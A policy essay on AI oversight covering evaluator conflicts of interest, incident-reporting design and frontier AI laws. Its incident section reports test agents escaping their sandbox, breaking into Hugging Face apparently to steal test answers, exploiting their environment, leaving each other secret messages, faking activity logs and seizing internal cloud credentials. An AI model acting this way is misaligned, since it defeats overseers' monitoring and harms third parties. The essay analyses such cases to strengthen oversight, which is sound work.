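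Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, those charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked in philanthropy before co-founding the evaluation group Guidelight.

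Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that AEF-1 ignores established practice on conflicts of interest and has obvious loopholes, though some of his examples are stronger than others.

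The checklist covers evaluators' current jobs but not their past ones. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o.

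Neither case shows bias, and inside knowledge may have improved the work. But Bak-Coleman is right that evaluators should disclose such ties, especially when they involve the same model, as in Hewitt's case. A question about ties in the past four years would be easy to add.

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". METR had disclosed this itself, which is how Bak-Coleman found it. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover a possible job even though no specific question does.

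The example therefore shows a weak checklist more than a concealed conflict of interest. But disclosing the talks doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a future employer. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would solve that problem, though a small organisation might have nobody else with the right skills.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

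A rival's stake in an assessor is more likely to make the assessor too harsh than too lenient. OpenAI could cite the stake to dismiss an unfavorable report, but it gives readers little reason to doubt a favorable one. Two American heart associations use a compromise when writing medical guidelines. They let panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point because its ban on ownership covers all frontier companies, though a minority stake might not count as ownership.

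Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor usually has less control over a particular report than a factory has over an audit it buys, but donors help decide which evaluators exist and how large they grow. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. This is some evidence against crude influence, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as donors favouring groups that share their assumptions.

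Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. METR's co-founder, Beth Barnes, is a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). Barnes has written that opportunities to sell OpenAI shares came only intermittently, and that OpenAI did not allow donating them or giving them to another employee. In September 2021, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge removed most of the personal gain, but OpenAI's rules made the conflict of interest last longer than Barnes wanted.

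Such efforts answer part of the criticism. Bak-Coleman replies that the structure matters more than anyone's conduct, and that the public has to see evaluators as legitimate. But almost every funder of this work has some interest in AI, including governments that use it. Evaluators could at least publish their major donors' stakes in AI companies, which would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

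The prospect of future access is an especially important threat to independence because it can influence even evaluators with no shares, fees or job offers. Suppose the chance of a return invitation is *f* after a favourable report and *h* after a harsh one, and a return visit is worth *V* to the evaluator. The expected loss from a harsh report is then (*f* − *h*) × *V*. If the chances are 90% and 50% and a visit is worth $2 million, the loss is $800,000. For a non-profit evaluator, *V* may consist mostly of data, publications and influence.

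Disclosure doesn't change any of the three numbers. The Forum's fourth condition forbids retaliation, but its only examples are lawsuits and funding. A company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say that its priorities have changed.

### Closeness and capture

Some ties between evaluators and companies develop during the assessment itself. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they primarily need access to people. But he warned that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

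Both of Chiodo's points are plausible, and together they mean that good access tends to weaken independence. The Gujarat trial is of limited help here because its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial shows that better incentives can overcome the ties between a factory and an occasional visitor, but they may not overcome ties formed over months of working side by side.

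Evaluators could limit the damage by having different people gather the evidence and judge it. Embedded staff could interview engineers and collect records, and colleagues who have never met anyone at the company could use that material to write the conclusions. Those colleagues would miss some of what the interviewers sensed but couldn't document, and more people would see confidential material. Companies could also host several evaluators, as the Forum recommends, so that one captured team would stand out if the others reached different conclusions.

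Chiodo and Edwards also distrust redaction. Amodei had proposed letting Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any such right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His view goes too far, because nobody should publish a working method for getting past a biological weapons filter. Edwards makes the better point that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR can object publicly to a redaction, but Anthropic still decides. A neutral arbiter who could read both versions would make the rule more credible.

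### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

An evaluator who relies on conversations with staff needs them to feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

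OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to communication with METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further public details.

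The three researchers dispute this, and each describes a different reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department did not complete her request to remove it.
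- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers' joint letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In the letter, published on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site, and any wrongdoing in dealing with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

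The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The worst outcome feared in the letter did not happen, because OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. The programme restricts contact with employees, but no public evidence connects those restrictions to the dismissals.

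Even if OpenAI was justified, its failure to give details creates a problem for evaluators. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so some will avoid evaluators. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the staff who help them. A written agreement on what employees may share, in force before an assessment begins, would let employees show that a conversation was within the rules and let a company with a genuine complaint identify the rule an employee broke.

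### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies could make evaluators less dependent on developers. Each addresses some ties and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Main ties it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment | Selection and future access, if developers still choose |
| Assignment by a third party | Selection and future access | Shares, friendships and hopes of a job |
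| Cooling-off periods | Recent employment and job offers | Payment, donors and future access |
| Rotation | Friendships and dependence on one client | The value of a lenient reputation to other clients |
| An overseer of auditors | Any tie that its checks can expose | Selection and payment, unless it controls those too |

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would use it to pay evaluators a fixed fee. The fee has to cover the cost of good work, but a high fee alone may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Evaluators would also still depend on the developer for future access if it decides whom to invite.

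If a third party assigns evaluators and the developer has no say in who returns, a harsh report doesn't reduce an evaluator's chance of being assigned again. Because there are so few evaluators, the third party would have to match them to tasks by skill instead of drawing lots. Developers also have a legitimate interest in vetting the people they let in. OpenAI, for instance, can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The third party could let a developer object to a particular person on such grounds, then decide whether the objection was reasonable.

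Rotation alone has a poor record. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and nearly three in ten readings there were still falsely reported as passing. A lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could expect work from another. Rotation is more useful against bias that comes from friendship, and an AI evaluation organisation with enough qualified staff could rotate them without ending its relationship with the developer.

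Cooling-off periods can require a developer's former employees to wait before assessing it, or evaluators to wait before joining a developer they have assessed. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. California dropped a 12-month ban on auditors joining companies they had audited, and long bans would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. A reasonable compromise is to reserve long bans for the people who lead assessments and sign the conclusions.

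After Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law created an accounting board that decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator argued for mandatory rotation of auditors, but the law did not include it, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

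An overseer also has to check the evaluators' work. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors even before the trial, but it thought their reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them only as a formality. An AI overseer that only collected conflict-of-interest forms could end up in the same position. It would learn more by having a second team, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, rerun a random sample of each evaluator's tests. Developers could agree to this in the current pilots without a new law or national board, as long as they kept the tested model versions available.

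## Incident reporting

Incident reporting gathers information about failures that an embedded evaluator would miss, since the evaluator sees only one developer during one visit. These include kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a safeguard failed. A near miss is an incident that almost caused harm, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident. Suppose a developer's deception detector cannot read one of the channels its AI agents use to exchange messages. This is a hazard. If agents use the channel to plan a break-in and a firewall happens to stop them, the developer has had a near miss. If the firewall also fails, the break-in causes harm. Researchers learn the same thing about the detector in both cases, but existing reporting laws mostly apply only after harm.

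### What tests before release cannot show

Even a long run of tests without a failure puts only a loose upper limit on how often a technique fails. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence. A system that does ten million runs a day could pass those tests and still fail 3,000 times a day.

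The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but it often doesn't, because users make requests that testers never imagined and models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Reports from real use are the main way to find out how a technique performs outside tests, but they need to come with the number of runs, because thirty failures in a million runs is much worse than thirty in a billion.

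Public databases supply little of this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from deployed systems, not of near misses or vulnerabilities. The database's entry on the Hugging Face break-in collects press stories. This method is sensible for events that reach the press, but many of the failures most instructive to alignment researchers happen inside developers, where journalists don't see them.

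### From a failure to a lesson

A working incident reporting system starts with detection. Monitoring software may catch a failure, or an employee, a user or a victim may notice it. If a failure goes undetected, the lack of reports looks the same as safety. Developers can also have evidence of a failure without realizing it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident quickly led developers to identify similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light.

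Whoever notices a failure needs a duty or an incentive to report it. Reporting brings a developer legal work, embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while competitors and the public get most of the benefit. A voluntary system will therefore receive reports mainly from the most candid companies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that those companies then face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

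A common form makes incident reports comparable. Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They want reports to include how hard it was for the model to escape its test environment, what instructions and incentives it had, and which safeguards the developer had switched off. They also want reports to state how long detection took, whether anything similar had happened before, and how soon the developer warned the people affected. Without such details, an agency can't tell a weak test environment from an unusually dangerous model, and the two need different remedies.

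Triage sorts reports by how soon somebody must act. Without it, an urgent warning can wait behind routine ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years to come. Arnold and Llerena would reserve the fastest deadlines for a small group of severe incidents. If writing a full report would get in the way of repairs, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later. Under such a scheme, an agency might pass on news of a continuing attack within hours but count familiar, harmless failures once a quarter.

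They suggest that even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. That seems right for the analysis, but other organisations may need a warning long before anyone can explain what went wrong. Issuing the warning separately, ahead of the analysis, would let victims hear quickly without forcing engineers to guess at causes.

The state laws are weak on the next step, investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that the laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Lost evidence limits what anyone can conclude later. In the Hugging Face case, several state attorneys general had to ask OpenAI after the event to preserve internal documents.

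Finally, somebody has to return the lessons to people who can use them. OpenAI's investigation found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools didn't work. Other developers that train agents similarly could check their records for the same problem, but only if they hear about it. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which developers receive safety information from the system only if they contribute to it. This rewards participation but leaves the least cooperative developers without warnings that might protect the public, so warnings about severe risks should probably go to everyone.

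### Deadlines and definitions

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require reports of a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" instead, and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | In force | First report due | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
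| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The same |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A serious incident |

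The definition of a reportable incident matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Arnold and Llerena explain that the states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The highest threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and a government would almost certainly learn of such an event without a report.

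The remaining kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer may need weeks of investigation to decide whether an incident meets these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce such information, so the law should not require it before a report is due.

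They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that suggest advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. They would use this broad definition only for light reports, and narrower ones for more burdensome disclosures. They would also give an agency limited power to refine the rules as the technology changes.

Defining which incidents must be reported can take years. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left important definitions to a federal agency. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, June 2026). Khan was warning about a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, which relies on the phrase "critical safety incident". The cyber law covers organisations ranging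 from hospitals to power companies, so an AI agency with only a handful of developers to regulate could reasonably move faster. Lawmakers could also avoid the delay by writing a few concrete triggers into the statute, such as an agent's unauthorised access to the internet, and letting the agency revise them later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The table combines Sabin's account of OpenAI's technical report with OpenAI's earlier announcement (OpenAI, 2026) and what Hugging Face made public.

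| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to, and an agent using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI; on-call staff traced the activity to agents and decided that the evaluation could continue |
| Weekend of July 11 | The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion itself |
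| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI said the models had also got into accounts on four other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI published the warnings from May and June |

Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relays a report of a ten-day delay, counted from the attack, which includes time before OpenAI had worked out what had happened. OpenAI may therefore have been slow to understand the incident more than slow to admit it.

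It is also unclear how soon the government knew. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that doesn't establish when it did so.

People at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving in May and again on June 27, but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes warnings look clearer, and staff who run hacking tests must see a lot of strange behaviour. But agents that reach the internet from a closed environment have already defeated a safeguard, so the event is an incident even if nothing else happens.

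If a law had required OpenAI to report any such escape within 15 days, and the deadline had run from late May, the report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack. If the deadline had run only from the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12, during the weekend of the attack. A 72-hour deadline running from the alert would have required a report by June 30. The start of a deadline can therefore matter as much as its length. Even an early report might not have prevented anything, because a state agency would have had to recognize its importance when OpenAI's own staff did not.

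No law clearly required a report of the hack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on a set task and, as far as they knew, was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

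They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception easier to establish than it was in July or when Snow spoke. An increase in catastrophic risk is still the hardest condition to establish, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the incident meets that condition, so a developer that would prefer not to report can probably find a defensible reason not to.

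It is equally uncertain whether New York's law would have required a report, because it shares California's definition, and the law was not yet in force. Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and the AI Act's duties generally apply to models on the European market. They may apply more readily to the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

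In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defines such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

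The proposal probably wouldn't cover the serious incident on July 19, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and read hundreds of stored secrets. No third party was involved, but an agent that can take over its developer's systems may be able to disable the monitoring that everyone else relies on. The proposal might also miss the signals from May. California could adopt OpenAI's wording as one trigger and add another for any escape from a test environment.

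### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but so far it hasn't covered most of the relevant incidents. Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 applied to none of these.

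At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't easily check, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). CalMatters (2025) reports that the Legislature and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether developers ignored the law or had no incidents that met its definition.

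A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is fair, because a stolen laptop at an AI company doesn't belong in the same system as a model that escapes its test environment. But the state's view of the risk has changed since the law passed. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a new set of recommendations on November 18 included wider incident reporting. The announcement cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

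### What aviation did about near misses

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because of a misunderstanding about their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

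The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details from the reports, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, typically around 100,000 a year in recent years.

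*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility of a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The most useful features to copy are using separate bodies to learn from incidents and to punish violations, and giving limited protection to people who report promptly.

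The anonymity of aviation reporting is much harder to copy. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name could come from almost any of them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and anyone who read that a swarm of agents had attacked a model-hosting company during a hacking test would soon guess which developer was responsible. A reporting system for AI incidents could publish combined figures for common failures, but it can't realistically hide who was behind a large and unusual one.

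Pilots mainly report their own mistakes, but an engineer at an AI company would be reporting on an employer, and a regulator's waiver would not protect that engineer from being fired. Serious plane crashes are also hard to conceal, and a separate federal board has legal powers to investigate them, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows an incident took place. Confidential reports would therefore have to supplement mandatory ones rather than replace them.

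Pilots choose whether to report mistakes to aviation's system, so a rise in reports may mean more mistakes or only more willingness to report them. Such reports can reveal a kind of failure, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. This limit matters particularly for alignment research, because estimating how often a technique fails requires mandatory counts from developers who all search for failures with equal effort.

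### Silence, floods and secrets

A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report what its risk assessments uncover but may decide how thorough to make them, it has a reason to do less. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports. A minimum standard for monitoring would help in the same way, since a developer could no longer avoid reporting problems by choosing not to look for them.

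Legal trouble after a disclosure may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Within weeks of its disclosure, OpenAI received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which is some evidence that one company's disclosure can put pressure on others to follow, at least while the public is paying attention. Lawmakers could follow aviation by reducing penalties for honest mistakes that are reported promptly, while still allowing victims to sue.

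Whether an agency would receive too many reports depends on who has to file them. If six frontier developers each filed ten a week, it would receive about 3,100 a year, a small fraction of what NASA handles. The US cyber law, by contrast, could apply to more than 300,000 organisations. AI reporting would approach that scale if it covered everyone who deploys an agent. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting must cover more than frontier models, because by early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded tools were designed for unconstrained environments. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

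That argument is a good reason to gather information about smaller systems, but it doesn't follow that every small business should file the same form as OpenAI. Companies that host or sell agents could count failures across their customers and report the totals, filing individual reports only for serious harm. An agency could then begin with frontier developers and expand as it learned which reports were useful.

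Secrecy is a harder problem because a useful report may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit or a method that competitors would like to copy. Kolt and colleagues would share details of training runs only with government bodies, but would also share information on harms, near misses and safeguards with participating developers and independent experts. They admit that these categories overlap, since an alignment technique can reveal how a developer makes a model capable as well as safe.

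Incident reports are useless if the people who could act on them cannot see them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to respond to a national security risk. They would let states pass such information to the federal government and, where appropriate, to allied countries and vulnerable companies. Publication can often wait until the weakness is fixed. When OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw, OpenAI privately told the software's maker so that it could fix the flaw. A reporting agency could do the same and set a fixed date after which the public learns what happened.

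## Legal authority to require, protect and stop

An agency that receives an alarming incident report can do little about it without legal power over the developer. Three powers matter most for alignment techniques. The power to require lets the state make developers run tests, publish safety plans or hire auditors. The power to protect shields the people who check that work from dismissal and lawsuits. The power to stop lets an official hold back a model or take it out of use.

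The powers to require tests, protect staff who report the results, and stop releases are each weak without the others. Suppose a reliable deception detector exists and a developer's newest model would fail it. If the law requires the test but doesn't protect staff, a manager can discard the result, and the engineer who noticed may keep quiet for fear of being fired. Without a legal requirement, the developer may never run the test, and protected staff would have no result to report. With both powers in place, the result reaches an agency, but if the agency can only issue fines, the developer may still release the model. An agency that can halt releases but can't require tests or protect staff will rarely find out when to do so.

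### What the accord and the state laws require

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. An independent committee of the board hears from all three and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

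The accord had no dates until December. The companies then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to Stan. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors could therefore start a month before they have any agreed standards to check against, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

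The state laws ask for less in some respects, but a state can enforce them.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
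| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Civil penalties |

None of these laws specifies a particular test. A developer could leave deception almost entirely out of its testing plans and still comply, as long as its published framework made no promise about it. But SB 53 does hold companies to their own commitments, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) explains. A company that copied the accord's four layers into its California framework would make its moral promise legally binding. That rule also gives cautious legal departments a reason to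 promise as little as possible.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If holding back a model for a month would cost it $100 million, the largest fine for one violation shouldn't change its decision, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit in which the violation counts as evidence of carelessness, may deter it more.

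### Protecting the people who check

SB 53 has the strongest whistleblower rules of the three state laws. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

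These rules in SB 53 leave out some of the people and conversations that matter most to an evaluator. An infrastructure engineer may be the first to see that someone has switched off a monitor, but may not count as a safety employee. Outside evaluators are also not on the list of people to whom staff can safely report concerns. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. This part of SB 53 might do little to help an employee in the position he describes, though other employment law could apply.

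Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest measures to legislate, because Congress can borrow from SB 53 and from two financial laws, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. Lawmakers would still have to choose which disclosures to protect, define them clearly, and decide where an employee can bring a claim. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining the term, so employees couldn't be sure their reports would be protected.

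Federal drafts have become weaker on whistleblower protection. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The following month, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, but confidentiality gives an engineer little protection when only a few people knew about the incident.

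The FRONTIER Act would give auditors far more protection. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed the rules could not be held liable. This would remove the fear of bankruptcy that might keep small firms from auditing the most dangerous systems. But it would also shield merely careless auditors from lawsuits, leaving the threat of losing their licence as their main incentive to do good work. A cap on damages, or immunity only for auditors that took reasonable care, would preserve more of that incentive.

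The bill gives unlicensed researchers no such safe harbour. A university group that probes a public model without permission can lose its accounts and may face a legal claim that it broke the developer's terms of service or an anti-hacking law. Such researchers often have the least money for lawyers and no commercial reason to be lenient with the developer.

### Tests without a veto

None of the three state laws authorizes an official to block a model's release. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

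Federal testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with fewer safeguards so that CAISI can see what a model can do. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House reviewed a model-vetting framework with leading companies but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't know what a model had to do to pass.

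OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests mandatory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

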